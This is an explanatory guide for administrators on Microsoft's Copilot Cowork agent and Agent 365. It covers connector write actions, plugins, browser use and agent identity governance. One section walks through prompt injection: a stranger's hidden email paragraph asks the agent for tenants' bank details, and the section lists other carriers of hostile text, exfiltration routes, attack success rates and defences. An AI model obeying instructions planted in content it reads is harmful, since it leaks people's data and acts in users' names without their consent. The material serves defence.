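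Microsoft is retiring an older setting that some European companies use to allow Claude in Word, Excel and PowerPoint but not in the rest of Copilot, including Cowork. *Microsoft Claude Models Move to EU Data Boundary in 2026* (erik365.blog, 2026) reports that tenants using it will move to "All users" unless an administrator picks another option. These companies need to review the setting before 9 December because the move could make Claude available in Cowork. Administrators still have to enable Cowork itself.

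### Whether the data "remains within Microsoft 365"

In the application card, Microsoft names Anthropic as the supplier of Cowork's models and then states, "Your organizational data remains within Microsoft 365". *M365 Copilot Adds Choice (and Risk) with Anthropic’s Claude* (Berry, 2026), updated in June, found that data sent to Claude still left Azure.

The statement is accurate for stored data, such as the dealers' emails in the manager's mailbox and the finished deck in OneDrive. But it is inaccurate for the excerpts Cowork sends to Claude, and may be inaccurate for web searches. Microsoft makes its stronger promise, that no data leaves Microsoft, only for models it hosts itself.

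Moving Claude into the EU Data Boundary changes the country where data is processed, but Anthropic remains a subprocessor. The move is enough for a company that only has to keep its data in Europe. But if the machine maker has promised its dealers that only Microsoft will process their emails, it has to turn Claude off.

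## Skills, plugins, connectors and the local browser

Turning off Claude keeps data from Anthropic, but Cowork can still send data to other companies through connectors, which link it to services outside Microsoft 365. Users can also add custom skills, install plugins that bundle skills with connectors, or let Cowork use websites through a browser on their own computer.

### Custom skills

A custom skill is a text file called SKILL.md that contains a name, a description and instructions. A recruiter might write one so that every candidate summary has the same headings. The file is stored in the recruiter's OneDrive, and Cowork looks for custom skills there at the start of each conversation. Microsoft allows each user up to 50 custom skills, each with up to 20 companion files. Microsoft describes the companion files as reference data, but they can include scripts.

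A skill gives Cowork no new permissions, but it can change how Cowork uses the ones it has. If a recruiter's skill for summarizing candidates includes an instruction to add each candidate's references, Cowork may search the recruiter's mail for those references every time, even when the summary is going to ten interviewers.

Heil reports that users can share custom skills with colleagues through OneDrive. Because Microsoft doesn't validate these skills, a colleague who can't read code has to trust whoever wrote the script. In November, Microsoft wrote that "admins decide which plugins and skills their organization can use", but any employee can write a skill, and Microsoft's June guide for administrators has no setting for custom skills. Microsoft probably meant skills that come in plugins.

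### Plugins

A plugin uses the same package format as a Teams app. According to Microsoft's *Manage plugins for Copilot Cowork*, users can get plugins from the Microsoft 365 App Store, and administrators can install them for everyone or for chosen groups. Users can't remove a plugin that an administrator installed, but they can switch it off in their own conversations. The store offers plugins for Microsoft's Dynamics 365 business software and for outside services such as Atlassian and Miro.

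Microsoft checks each plugin's package, skills, connectors and compliance with security requirements before the plugin appears in the store. A connector's abilities can change after that check because Cowork fetches the current list of tools, which are operations such as creating a ticket, from the connector's server while it is working. A plugin that could only read tickets when Microsoft checked it might later be able to delete them.

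Microsoft is extending this method to other agents and connectors in Copilot. Publishers previously had to repackage and revalidate their product before users saw a new tool, according to Microsoft's notice, reproduced in itelio's *Introducing dynamic tool discovery for MCP-based agents and connectors*.

Some plugins never go through the store. Heil reports that users can upload packages, including ones made for Claude, which Cowork converts along with their skills and connectors. Users can then share an uploaded plugin with specific colleagues, but need an administrator's approval to publish it to the whole organisation. Microsoft offers no single setting to prevent this sharing. Administrators can block a plugin afterwards, but the block affects only new conversations, so a long task already using the plugin continues.

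In June, Microsoft described uploads as a tool for testing and told administrators to control them through their custom app policies. A company should check whether those policies also stop uploads from Cowork's own plugin page. If they don't, the company can disable the whole plugin system, but it would also lose the plugins it has approved.

### Connectors that can change data

Most of the recent changes are to federated connectors, which fetch data from an outside service when Copilot needs it. They use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI assistants to other software. In April, Microsoft still described these connectors as read-only.

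On 9 November, Microsoft's *Turn Copilot insights into action with connector write capabilities* (2026) announced that write actions were generally available in Copilot Chat and Cowork. Copilot can now create, update and delete data in a connected service if the connector's publisher provides tools to do so, but Researcher can still only read data.

The catalogue contains several hundred services, including Slack, QuickBooks and Shopify, according to Xcelcor's *Copilot can now edit and delete data in your other apps* (2026). Microsoft has not published a list of which connectors can write data. It advises administrators to review each connector's capabilities, privacy terms and third-party agreements. The privacy terms matter because anything Cowork writes to an outside service leaves Microsoft's service boundary.

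### Changing a project ticket

Suppose a support manager at an online shop asks Cowork to read an email thread about a checkout fault, add the cause to the matching ticket in Jira (Atlassian's project-tracking software) and close the ticket. Microsoft's announcement includes a similar example.

The manager first has to sign in to Jira, which an administrator can't do for them. Cowork keeps this authorisation until the manager or an administrator revokes it. Microsoft 365 then checks whether the manager may read the emails, and Jira checks whether the manager's Jira account may edit the ticket. If that account can edit tickets in 40 projects, so can Cowork. Heil therefore considers narrow permissions in the outside service to be the most important control on write actions.

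Cowork can read the ticket without asking, because tools that only read start on "Always allow". Before changing the ticket, it shows a card with the names of the tool and the connector and the details it will send. The manager can check the ticket number and the text, then choose one of four options:

- "Allow once" runs the action and asks again next time.
- "Allow for conversation" stops further requests for that tool until the conversation ends.
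- "Always allow" stops them in later conversations too.
- "Cancel" leaves the ticket unchanged.

Purview's audit log records Cowork's interactions with its plugins. Jira's history should also show the change, presumably under the manager's name, since Cowork used the manager's sign-in. An investigator may need both logs to tell whether the manager or Cowork closed the ticket. If Cowork deletes a ticket by mistake, recovering it depends on Jira.

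Some plugin connectors may not identify the manager to the outside service. Microsoft lets plugins use OAuth, a standard way for users to authorise access to their own accounts, but it also supports API keys and connections without sign-in. An API key is a password for software, and a whole company may share one. The outside service might then recognise only the company and let Cowork do things that the manager's own account couldn't. Administrators should check the sign-in method before they approve a plugin.

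The approval card also depends on a correct description of each tool. Microsoft requires publishers submitting federated connectors to confirm that every tool has a "readOnlyHint", which marks whether the tool only reads data. Copilot presumably uses this marker to decide which tools need approval. If so, a tool that deletes tickets but is marked read-only could run without a card. Microsoft asks for a test account when it reviews these connectors, so it could catch the error, but plugins that users upload don't go through the store's checks.

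### Who can remove the approval step

Microsoft's release note says that each write action "requires explicit user confirmation", but Xcelcor points out that, according to the documentation, users can choose "Always allow". Xcelcor advises companies to plan around the documentation. This is sound advice because Microsoft's announcement also says that "Always allow" removes the confirmation step.

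"Always allow" lasts longer than the "Don't ask again" option for emails, which applies only to the current conversation. It stays in force until the user changes it or the publisher changes the tool. If the publisher changes the tool, it goes back to "Needs approval". This reset helps if the publisher gives a harmless tool new powers, but not if the support manager clicks "Always allow" in December and Cowork uses the unchanged tool to close the wrong ticket in March.

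An automated task can use the same permission. Heil reports that each user can now have up to 25 scheduled prompts, compared with five in June. If the support manager has a saved Jira sign-in and an always-allowed tool, a scheduled task could close tickets every night without anyone checking them.

Heil found no documented setting that lets an administrator force approval or remove the "Always allow" option. Administrators also can't turn on a connector without its write tools, which Microsoft says "aren't enabled separately" (quoted in KBY Technologies' *Copilot Federated Connectors Write and Delete Data*).

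Administrators may still be able to block a particular tool. KBY Technologies reports that Microsoft lists tool-level blocking in the admin centre, under Agents > Tools. This could let a company block ticket deletion but keep the rest of the Jira connector. Xcelcor, however, found only an on-off control for each connector. A company can test this by blocking one tool and then trying to use it in Cowork. If the block doesn't work, the company can remove employees' permission to delete tickets in Jira, but they then won't be able to delete them by hand either.

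### The browser on the user's computer

Many supplier portals and older internal systems have no connector. Cowork can use their websites instead, by opening a hidden Microsoft Edge tab on the user's computer with the user's existing sign-ins. Microsoft's examples include filing an expense report in Concur, an online expenses service.

In March, Spataro said that Cowork works "only in a cloud environment." That is no longer true for companies that turn on browser use, which is off by default. Cowork still runs their tasks in Microsoft's cloud, but it opens and operates websites on the employee's device.

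Microsoft promises that passwords, cookies and session tokens (which keep a user signed in) stay on the device, but it doesn't promise this for the contents of web pages. Cowork can take screenshots in Edge, according to Brink's *Enable or Disable Copilot Cowork in Microsoft Edge on Windows 11*, and the AI model runs on remote servers. If Cowork opens a payroll page, it presumably has to send some of it to the model.

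Cowork has the same access to websites as the user. If an employee has signed in to a personal bank account in the same Edge profile, Cowork can reach that account too. Browser use can also bypass a block on a connector. For example, Cowork may be able to open Jira's website even if an administrator has disabled the Jira connector.

Browser tasks are subject to the company's existing controls on the device, including web filtering, DLP rules for the browser and Conditional Access, which sets the conditions for signing in. Cowork also follows the company's lists of allowed, blocked and view-only sites in Edge. The company therefore has more control over browser tasks than over code in the sandbox, whose traffic never crosses the company's network. But Microsoft mentions no separate list of sites for Cowork, so blocking a site for the agent may also block it for employees.

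The first time Cowork needs the browser, the user must select "I understand" in a consent notice. Cowork also asks for approval before it submits personal data or changes something on a site. It works in a hidden tab, which it brings to the front if the site needs a security code or a new sign-in. While the tab is hidden, the user sees only short progress messages like "Submitting form", and may not notice a mistake, such as a wrong expense category, until the approval card appears.

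Browser tasks work only while the user's browser session is active, so scheduled tasks can't use them. This limit prevents Cowork from operating websites overnight with nobody there, though *Copilot Cowork browser use* (2026), a futurework.blog test, treats it as a drawback. The test's mixed results are also a reason for caution. In August, while the feature was still in preview, Cowork built an agent through a Microsoft website, but some attempts failed, one because Cowork couldn't find the right data source.

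Administrators can also control browser use through Edge. Brink describes a policy for Edge 152 and later that forces the feature on or off for everyone who uses a computer, or leaves the choice to each user. A company could use it to block Cowork from using the browser on its finance team's computers while allowing it elsewhere. Without the policy, each user has a switch in Edge that is off by default.

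### What administrators can control

Administrators give people access to Cowork by including it in a spending policy, however small the budget. Suppose a company gives 20 pilot users a generous budget and limits everyone else to one credit, expecting this to keep them out. According to Heil, the one-credit policy would give the whole company access. People can also start tasks after reaching their limit, because Microsoft doesn't check limits immediately. Spending policies add new services by default, so administrators should check both existing and new policies for Cowork.

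Connector settings are spread across several parts of the admin centre. Administrators can allow or block connectors by type of publisher, choose which users may have them, or manage connectors individually. Since 5 October, Microsoft has applied a tenant-wide setting called "Allowed agent types" to connectors too, according to itelio's *Manage Copilot connectors (Global setting) from Agent 365*. Companies that took no action kept whatever that setting already allowed. Blocking all outside publishers also blocks their future connectors, but it removes their agents and plugins.

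| Feature | Default | What administrators can do | What users decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cowork | Off | Turn on billing and choose who has access through spending policies | Whether to request access, if Cowork is visible to them |
| Custom skills | Available to Cowork users | Review changes in the audit log; no documented off switch as of June | Which skills to write, use and share |
| Plugins | Varies; the Dynamics 365 Sales and Customer Service integrations are on | Install, limit to groups, block, or turn off all plugins | Which available plugins to add or switch off, and whether to upload and share their own |
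| Connectors | Some Microsoft connectors are on; Microsoft doesn't state the default for outside publishers | Allow or block by publisher type, limit to groups, or disable one at a time | Whether to sign in to the outside service |
| Write actions | Come with the connector and need approval | Disable the connector, and possibly block individual tools | Whether to approve each action or choose "Always allow" |
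| Browser use | Off | Turn on for the tenant; force on or off through Edge policy | Whether to accept the consent notice |
| Websites | The company's existing rules for Edge | Allow, block or make sites view-only | Which sites to stay signed in to |

Heil notes that a Copilot administrator can manage Cowork's plugins, but only a Global Administrator or Search Administrator can manage federated connectors. A Copilot administrator who blocks the Atlassian plugin to keep Cowork out of Jira may therefore need a colleague to check the separate Atlassian connector, and should also find out whether Cowork can still open Jira in Edge.

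## Malicious instructions hidden in content, and the defences against them

Cowork reads text written by people outside the company through mailboxes, websites and connectors, and some of that text may contain instructions meant for the agent. Microsoft (2025) called prompt injection, in which the agent obeys instructions in text it reads, one of the most widely used techniques in the AI vulnerabilities reported to it.

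### How an email becomes an instruction

Suppose a property manager asks Cowork to list the repair quotes in the week's email. Cowork fetches the emails and sends their text to the AI model together with the manager's request. One email, from a stranger, includes a paragraph meant for AI assistants that asks for the tenants' bank details.

The model receives the user's request and the emails in a single stream of text. Microsoft explains that attackers exploit the model's inability to distinguish the user's instructions from the material it is working on. Developers train models to follow instructions in ordinary language, and the stranger's paragraph is such an instruction. The model may ignore it, mention it in the summary or obey it, whereas a human assistant would wonder why a stranger was giving orders.

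In older software, attackers could similarly run database commands by typing them into forms meant for names and addresses. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the data to the database separately. Language models have no equally reliable way to separate commands from data.

The manager may never see the paragraph, because an attacker can hide text from human readers while leaving it readable to the model. PromptArmor lists places other than email where Cowork can pick up hostile text, including Teams messages from guests, comments and speaker notes in shared files, meeting invitations, web pages and data returned by plugins. A custom skill, which Microsoft doesn't validate, can affect multiple conversations.

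An attacker may want to steal data or make the agent act in the user's name. For example, the agent could send a phishing link to the user's colleagues. The message would pass the usual checks for forged senders because it would come from the user's own account.

### Why correct permissions don't stop it

The property manager is allowed to open the tenants' bank details, so Cowork is too. SharePoint can't detect that the instruction to open the file came from an attacker, who doesn't need to sign in.

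Cleaning up overshared files reduces what an attack can steal, but it can't remove the files people need for their work. The manager needs the bank details to return deposits. Attackers can also choose whom to target. Office 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) warns that a successful attack on an executive could have serious consequences, because Copilot can reach everything in Microsoft 365 that the executive can.

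### What Microsoft documents for Cowork

In the June application card, Microsoft describes several protections for Cowork, but some of them have little to do with this attack.

User approval is the most relevant defence, because the property manager can cancel a message that would send bank details to an unknown address. It doesn't help if the data leaves through an action that needs no approval, or if the manager has got used to clicking "Send".

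Cowork also uses classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories. According to the card, the classifiers and filters check users' prompts and Cowork's responses for hate speech, violence, sexual content, self-harm and protected material. The stranger's email is neither a prompt nor a response, and a polite request for bank details falls into none of those categories. Cowork may have another classifier that looks for injected instructions, but Microsoft doesn't list one in the card.

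In its system instructions, Microsoft tells Cowork to decline inappropriate requests and maintain professional boundaries. The card doesn't mention an instruction to ignore commands found in emails or files. Such an instruction would help, but the model could still fail to follow it.

Microsoft's unpublished test results for Cowork cover this type of attack, which the card calls an "indirect jailbreak". Microsoft also lists the use of an organisation's own data as a safeguard, because answers based on real emails and documents contain less made-up information. However, this can increase the risk of prompt injection, because a stranger's email becomes part of that data as soon as it reaches the mailbox.

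For detection, Microsoft points Cowork customers to the Insider Risk Management template for risky AI use. Its signals feed into Defender XDR, Microsoft's system for investigating attacks. This may help a security team find the incident, but it can't recover the bank details if they have already been sent out.

### What Microsoft has published for its AI products generally

Microsoft described a wider set of defences in July 2025, eight months before it announced Cowork. It said it used several of them internally and offered them to customers for their own AI software. Cowork probably uses at least some of them, but Microsoft hasn't said which.

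One of these, Spotlighting, marks outside text so that the model can tell it apart from the user's instructions. Microsoft describes three versions:

- **Delimiting** puts a random marker before and after the outside text.
- **Datamarking** inserts a special character throughout the text, for example between every two words.
- **Encoding** converts the whole text into a code that the model can read, such as base64.

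In each version, the system instructions tell the model not to obey anything in the marked text. Encoding makes the difference most obvious, but the model then has to decode the contractors' quotes before it can compare them. Microsoft acknowledges that the versions differ in how well they prevent attacks and how much they affect the model's work, but gives no figures for either in the article.

Prompt Shields is a classifier trained on known attacks in several languages. It checks outside content before that content can affect the model's answer, and the application then has to block the content or respond in some other way. Microsoft updates the classifier as new techniques appear, so a new technique may go undetected until an update covers it.

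Microsoft assumes that some attacks will get past both defences, so it also tries to limit the damage. After the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that an attack could leak data through images in an AI answer, Microsoft blocked that route completely. It took similar steps against certain untrusted links.

Other methods were still research projects in 2025. TaskTracker looks for signs of an attack in the model's internal activity instead of in its text. In a public contest called LLMail-Inject, more than 800 participants tried to defeat prompt injection defences. Microsoft released their prompts, more than 370,000 in total, for other researchers to use.

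FIDES uses information-flow control, an older security method that tracks where information came from. Such software could label the stranger's email "external" and apply the same label to anything the model produces after reading the email. Before the agent sends a message, a separate program checks the label against a rule. If the rule forbids sending bank details after the agent has read external text, the program blocks the message, even if the model has followed the stranger's instructions.

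### The setting that excludes external email

A company can also stop Copilot from citing, summarising or drawing on emails from outside the organisation, although the emails stay in the user's inbox. Microsoft began previewing this DLP restriction in June 2026. It is off by default, and an administrator can apply it to chosen users.

*Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (Asböck, 2026) explains that the setting compares the sender's domain with the organisation's own list of domains and doesn't inspect the content. How cleverly an attack is written therefore doesn't affect its chance of getting past the setting.

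Microsoft doesn't say that the setting covers Cowork. Microsoft's *DLP to restrict processing external emails in M365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (2026) names only the two products in its title. In a roadmap entry from May, Microsoft (2026) also included agents that customers build in Copilot Studio and publish to Copilot. Microsoft (2026) did not mention external email when it listed the DLP restrictions it was extending to Cowork in September.

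Cowork may be covered anyway, because Microsoft wanted customers to use a single DLP policy for both products. An administrator can check by sending a test user a distinctively titled email from a private account, then asking Cowork about it once the policy is active. Until Cowork fails to find the email, the company should assume that the setting doesn't protect it in Cowork.

If the setting works in Cowork, the agent can't fulfil the property manager's request, because every contractor's quote comes from outside the company. Nor can it summarise customer complaints or prepare a reply about a contract renewal. The restriction also applies to emails that arrived before the company turned it on, so Copilot may answer the same question differently afterwards. Asböck found that Copilot tells users when it has restricted information, which should reduce the confusion.

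Microsoft lets an organisation link up to five tenants, such as those of companies in the same group, but Office 365 for IT Pros reports that the setting still treats email from the other tenants as external. The publication suggests applying the restriction only to likely targets, such as executives. This is a sensible compromise for people who can manage without Copilot's help with external email, but it wouldn't suit the property manager.

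The setting also doesn't cover Teams messages from guests, shared files or web pages. If a colleague forwards the stranger's email, the new sender is internal, so Copilot can presumably use it.

In May, Microsoft planned to make the finished version generally available in July 2026. It later moved the date to January 2027 and then, on 6 November, to June 2027.

### How often attacks succeed

Microsoft hasn't published attack success rates for Cowork. The closest figures are for Anthropic's Claude models, and several come from tests by the security company Gray Swan. The table combines results reported by VentureBeat and in two articles from The Decoder, *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

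| Model | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (2025) | Gray Swan, "very strong" attacks | 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten, 63% with 100 |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Agent using a graphical interface, without extra safeguards | 17.8% with one attempt, 78.6% with 200 |
| Opus 4.6 | Same, with safeguards | 57.1% with 200 attempts |
| Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment, without extra safeguards | 0% with 200 attempts |
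| Opus 4.8 (2026) | A different Gray Swan test | 5.5% with 15 attempts |
| Opus 5 (2026) | Same test as Opus 4.8 | 2.0% with 15 attempts |
| Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | 0% |

The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 is the most useful for Cowork's customers. Cowork offered Opus 4.8 when it became generally available in June and added Opus 5.5 in September, according to *New models and auto-routing come to M365 Copilot* (rquickenden, 2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 states that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt injection test Anthropic reported. The 2.0% figure is therefore a reasonable guide to Opus 5.5 on that kind of test. However, Anthropic adds that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

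The number of attempts matters because an attacker can send more than one email and may succeed after repeated failures. If each attack on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, there would be a 99% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. The measured figure was 63%, which suggests that some of the tested situations were much harder to attack than others.

Even a low success rate can add up across a company. If attackers made 15 attempts of the tested strength against each of 1,000 employees, and each set of 15 had a 2% chance of success, they would succeed against about 20 employees. This estimate is closer to what a determined attacker might achieve than to what a company would see in an ordinary week, because most spam is much cruder than the attacks in these tests.

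Anthropic's figures do not apply directly to Cowork, because attack success depends on the setting as well as the model. With 200 attempts, the attack success rate against Opus 4.6 was 0% in one setting and 78.6% in another. Cowork has its own tools, instructions and safeguards, which could make it safer or more exposed than the systems Anthropic tested.

Results for one model also don't apply to the others that Cowork offers. These include OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and, since November, Claude Fable 5.2, which Microsoft's *Available today* (2026) announced for Cowork. If the property manager leaves the model setting on Auto, Cowork chooses the model, and that choice determines how well the task resists an attack.

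The figures don't measure how much useful work the defences prevent. An agent that refused to open any email would get a perfect score but be useless to the property manager. Anthropic acknowledges that a different defence, the cybersecurity safeguards on Opus 5.5, blocks some harmless requests. It set those safeguards more strictly than usual while it worked to reduce the number of such requests they block. A company could test for this problem in Cowork by running 50 ordinary tasks with a protection on and again with it off, then comparing how many Cowork finishes correctly.

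### Lower odds or a fixed rule

Better models, Spotlighting and Prompt Shields all make an attack less likely to work, and Microsoft calls such defences probabilistic. They let the property manager keep using outside email and can help against attacks nobody has anticipated. They have also improved quickly, as the fall from 5.5% to 2.0% shows. But they can't guarantee that a particular malicious email will fail, and The Decoder notes that OpenAI has admitted the problem may never be fully solved.

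A deterministic defence blocks an action regardless of the model's output. The new "Restrict" option for outgoing email works this way. Even if the model follows all the stranger's instructions, the bank details stay in a draft unless the manager sends it. This guarantee is why Microsoft prefers deterministic defences where possible.

The guarantee covers only the routes the rule's designers thought of, which for "Restrict" means email. Microsoft had blocked some ways of leaking data from its AI products by 2025, but in May 2026 Willison described a new one that used emails Cowork sent to the user's own inbox. A rule can also contain a mistake, as the sandbox's network restrictions did.

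Fixed rules also block legitimate work. A rule against sending anything outside the company after reading external email would stop the theft of the bank details, but it would also stop Cowork from accepting a contractor's quote. Designers can block less legitimate work with narrower rules, such as one that lets Cowork reply to the contractor but not attach files from the tenants' folder.

Another approach is to have the agent commit to a plan before it reads any outside text. If the property manager asks only for a list of quotes, the plan contains no outgoing email, so the stranger can't add one. The stranger could still put a false price in the list. The agent would also be less able to adapt, for example when a quote refers to an earlier email that the agent hadn't planned to open.

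PromptArmor recommends a SharePoint setting that causes little inconvenience. It lets Copilot read files on a sensitive site but not obtain download links, so an attacker can't use a stolen link to fetch the whole file. The attacker could still steal whatever text Cowork has read. The property company could go further and restrict the bank details to a separate account that nobody uses with Cowork. The manager would then have to return deposits without Cowork's help, but a stranger could no longer use an email to reach the file through the manager's account.

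## Agent 365: the register of agents, their identities and their access

A company can set up Cowork carefully and still have hundreds of other agents that no administrator has checked. In an example from Microsoft (2026), the sales team builds agents in Salesforce, the data team in Databricks and the developers on Amazon's cloud. Each platform may keep its own record of its agents, so nobody has a complete list. If the person who built an agent changes jobs, the agent may keep running with access to customer data even though nobody is responsible for the agent.

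Agent 365 is meant to give the company that list, along with a named person for each agent and control over its access. When Microsoft introduced the product, it quoted customers as saying, "I can't tell what agents we have". Microsoft was promoting Agent 365, but the complaint is believable, because employees can now build agents without the IT department's help.

### From early access to 50 million agents

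In May 2025, Microsoft announced a preview of Entra Agent ID, which gives an agent its own entry in Entra ID, according to Petri's *Microsoft Targets Shadow AI and Agent Sprawl with New Entra Agent ID*. Agent 365 followed in early access at Ignite in November 2025. In Thurrott's *Microsoft Agent 365 is a New Management Platform for AI Agents* (2025), Charles Lamanna promised that IT leaders could track "every agent being used, built, or brought into the organization".

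Agent 365 became generally available to commercial customers on 1 May 2026, at $15 per user per month. Companies can also get it in Microsoft 365 E7, which Microsoft describes as a bundle of Agent 365, Microsoft 365 E5, Microsoft 365 Copilot and the Entra Suite.

Agent 365 is priced per person, not per agent. According to Microsoft, each licence covers someone who manages or sponsors agents, or who uses agents to do work on their behalf. If 800 employees use an agent to organise their inboxes, the company pays $12,000 a month. An agent that sorts support tickets by itself might need licences only for the few people who look after it, but a company should confirm this reading before setting a budget. One licence is enough to turn on Agent 365, according to Microsoft's overview, but it covers only one person.

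Microsoft says organisations had registered more than 50 million agents by 17 November 2026. The total does not show how many of these agents anyone is managing. Microsoft automatically adds agents built with three of its own tools (Foundry, Copilot Studio and Agent Builder), so the total presumably includes many abandoned experiments.

### The life of a support-ticket agent

Suppose a developer at a broadband provider uses Copilot Studio to build an agent that reads new support tickets, rates their urgency and assigns each to a team. The agent runs day and night, with no user signed in.

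The agent appears in the **registry**, a list in the Microsoft 365 admin centre. Pozin and Baroudi (2026) explain in *What's New in Agent 365* that an entry can show the agent's publisher, owner and platform, what it may read through Microsoft Graph, which tools it has and how much people use it. Some entries are much less detailed than others, depending on the platform. A map view shows which agents connect to each other, which would help the provider see, for example, that a billing agent depends on the ticket agent.

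If the developer asks to publish the agent, an administrator reviews its permissions and data access in the registry, then publishes or rejects it. The administrator can limit the agent to the support department and apply a template of existing policies from Entra, Purview, Defender and SharePoint. The template saves setting up each policy again for every agent.

Copilot Studio also gives the agent an **Entra Agent ID**. Administrators can then see in Entra's sign-in logs when the agent signed in, and can tell it apart from a person or an ordinary program. KBY Technologies' *Copilot Studio Entra Agent ID* (2026) reports that companies can't opt out of these identities for new Copilot Studio agents, and that Microsoft's pages give conflicting start dates for this policy, May and July. Older agents may still use Entra's ordinary application identities. Microsoft began moving these agents to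 Agent IDs in stages in August.

Every Agent ID comes from a blueprint, a template that can define the settings of many agents. If the provider builds 30 regional ticket agents from one blueprint, it can write one access rule for all 30. It can also stop all 30 by disabling the blueprint, so disabling one by mistake can be very disruptive. KBY Technologies warns that Copilot Studio's own blueprint appears in Entra as an unfamiliar application. An administrator who disables it while tidying up will prevent the company from creating, copying or restoring agents in Copilot Studio.

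Entra separates the agent's **owner** from its **sponsor**. The owner is usually a developer or IT specialist who handles settings and credentials. The sponsor is accountable for the agent's purpose and decides whether the company still needs it. Microsoft requires a sponsor for each new agent identity, but an owner is optional. If nobody names a sponsor, the developer becomes the sponsor, so the provider should probably name the head of support. A sponsor can disable the agent in an emergency, but only an owner or an administrator can turn it back on, according to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a log of changes to Microsoft's documentation.

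If the sponsor leaves the company, Entra automatically makes the sponsor's manager the new sponsor, according to Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization*. The agent therefore always has a sponsor on record, but the manager may never have heard of the agent. Administrators can set up automatic emails to notify the manager. Agent 365 has its own rule for reassigning agents without an owner. In May, that rule covered only agents built with Agent Builder.

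The ticket agent gets its **permissions** through Entra ID Governance, the part of Entra that manages who has access to what. The head of support can request an access package for the agent, an administrator can assign one, or the agent can request one through software. A package might combine permission to read a shared mailbox with membership of a group that can open the support team's files. When the package is about to expire, Entra notifies the sponsor, who can let the access end or ask for an extension, which needs fresh approval. The expiry date avoids the problem of the old salary link, which never expired.

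Someone also has to **review** whether the agent is still useful. In May, a Microsoft employee told customers on an event page (Perina, 2026) that companies handled these reviews manually and that Microsoft planned to automate more of the work. Microsoft has since added lifecycle policies to Entra as a preview. These policies can prompt sponsors to reconfirm an agent periodically, require a minimum number of sponsors and act on unused agents.

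The default inactivity policy, also in preview, notifies owners after 60 days without activity, disables the identity after 90 days and deletes it after 455, according to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*. An administrator has to turn it on. The policy would suit an abandoned experiment, but it could also disable an agent that prepares the annual accounts and is idle for the rest of the year. It would also miss the ticket agent if the provider moved to another ticket system and left the agent checking an empty queue every night. The agent would still count as active, so only a person is likely to notice that it no longer does anything useful.

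An administrator can retire the ticket agent by blocking or deleting it in the registry, or by disabling its identity in Entra. Disabling the identity prevents the agent from getting new access tokens but keeps its record. Deleting a Copilot Studio agent also deletes its identity, so KBY Technologies advises companies to export the audit trail first.

A company can also block every agent identity in its tenant at once. Microsoft warns that this can break existing agents and some of its own products. The block may also lead teams to run agents under ordinary application identities, which are harder to recognise as agents.

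### Acting for an employee or acting alone

The inbox assistant that the 800 employees use has delegated access, like Cowork, so it can open only what the employee using it can open. If an employee leaves and the company closes the account, the assistant loses its access to that mailbox.

The support-ticket agent has its own access, so it keeps working after its developer leaves. It doesn't inherit a user's permissions, so the company has to decide what the agent may open. Separate access can be safer than delegated access if the company grants the agent access to only one mailbox and one folder. But if the developer asks for permission to read all mail in the tenant and an administrator agrees, the agent can read far more than any one support employee can.

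Some agents also have a user account, with a mailbox and a presence in Teams. Colleagues could then email the ticket agent or mention it in a chat. Microsoft calls such an agent a "digital worker", and Copilot Studio began offering these accounts as a preview in October 2026.

### Conditional Access

Conditional Access, a feature of Entra ID, allows or refuses access based on circumstances such as the user's location or signs that someone has stolen an account. An agent needs a token from Entra ID to open a mailbox, and Entra ID checks the company's rules before issuing one. Microsoft's *Conditional Access for agent identities* explains that the relevant rules depend on who the token is for.

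The token that the inbox assistant requests is for the employee, so the rules for employees apply. A rule can require the employee to confirm the sign-in on a phone before the assistant reads any mail. A location rule checks where the employee signs in, not where the assistant's software runs.

An administrator could easily miss that a rule blocking all agent identities doesn't stop the inbox assistant, because the assistant doesn't use its own identity to open the mail. To stop it, the administrator has to write a rule for users that lists the assistant, or agents in general, as a blocked resource.

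The support-ticket agent's token is for the agent itself. The agent can't confirm a sign-in on a phone, so the only control available is to block it. A blocking rule can apply always or only when Entra flags the agent's identity as at risk. Microsoft suggests blocking all agent identities except approved ones, after a trial in report-only mode, which records what the rule would have blocked. The trial is worth the wait because if the administrator forgets to exempt the ticket agent, faults reported by customers could go unassigned all night.

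To manage larger numbers of agents, administrators can attach their own tags. In one of Microsoft's examples, a rule blocks every agent with the data sensitivity tag "Confidential", including agents that get the tag later. The rule would not block an untagged agent that handles confidential data.

| | Inbox assistant | Support-ticket agent | Agent with its own user account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose permissions it uses | The employee's | Its own | Those of its user account |
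| Where the administrator assigns the rule | Users or groups | The agent's identity or its blueprint | Agents acting as users |
| What the rule can do | Allow, limit or block access, or require another check | Block | Block, as of June 2026 |
| Likely mistake | Expecting a rule for agent identities to cover it | Forgetting to exempt it from a general block | Expecting a rule for "all users" to cover it |

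Microsoft has since documented more conditions for agents with user accounts, including network location and whether the device meets company rules.

Conditional Access protects only resources that use Entra ID for sign-in. If the ticket agent reaches an outside ticket system with an API key, Entra ID doesn't issue a token or check any rules. KBY Technologies points out that Conditional Access for agents is also unavailable in tenants that use Security defaults, a basic set of sign-in protections common in small companies.

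A new rule may not take effect immediately. Entra ID normally checks the rules when an agent requests a token, so an agent that already has one may be able to keep using it until the token expires or a serious security event forces a new check.

Conditional Access for agents also costs more than it once did. Microsoft used to warn in its documentation that the feature would soon need an Agent 365 licence, and *Licensing Conditional Access* (2026) compares two versions of the page to show that the requirement was in place by August. In November, Microsoft listed two ways to qualify: Microsoft 365 E7, or Agent 365 together with at least Entra ID P1 or Microsoft 365 E3. Rules based on an agent's risk need the more expensive Entra ID P2 or Microsoft 365 E5. A company without these licences can see its agents' identities in Entra but can't apply Conditional Access rules to them.

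### Agents on Amazon, Google, Salesforce and other platforms

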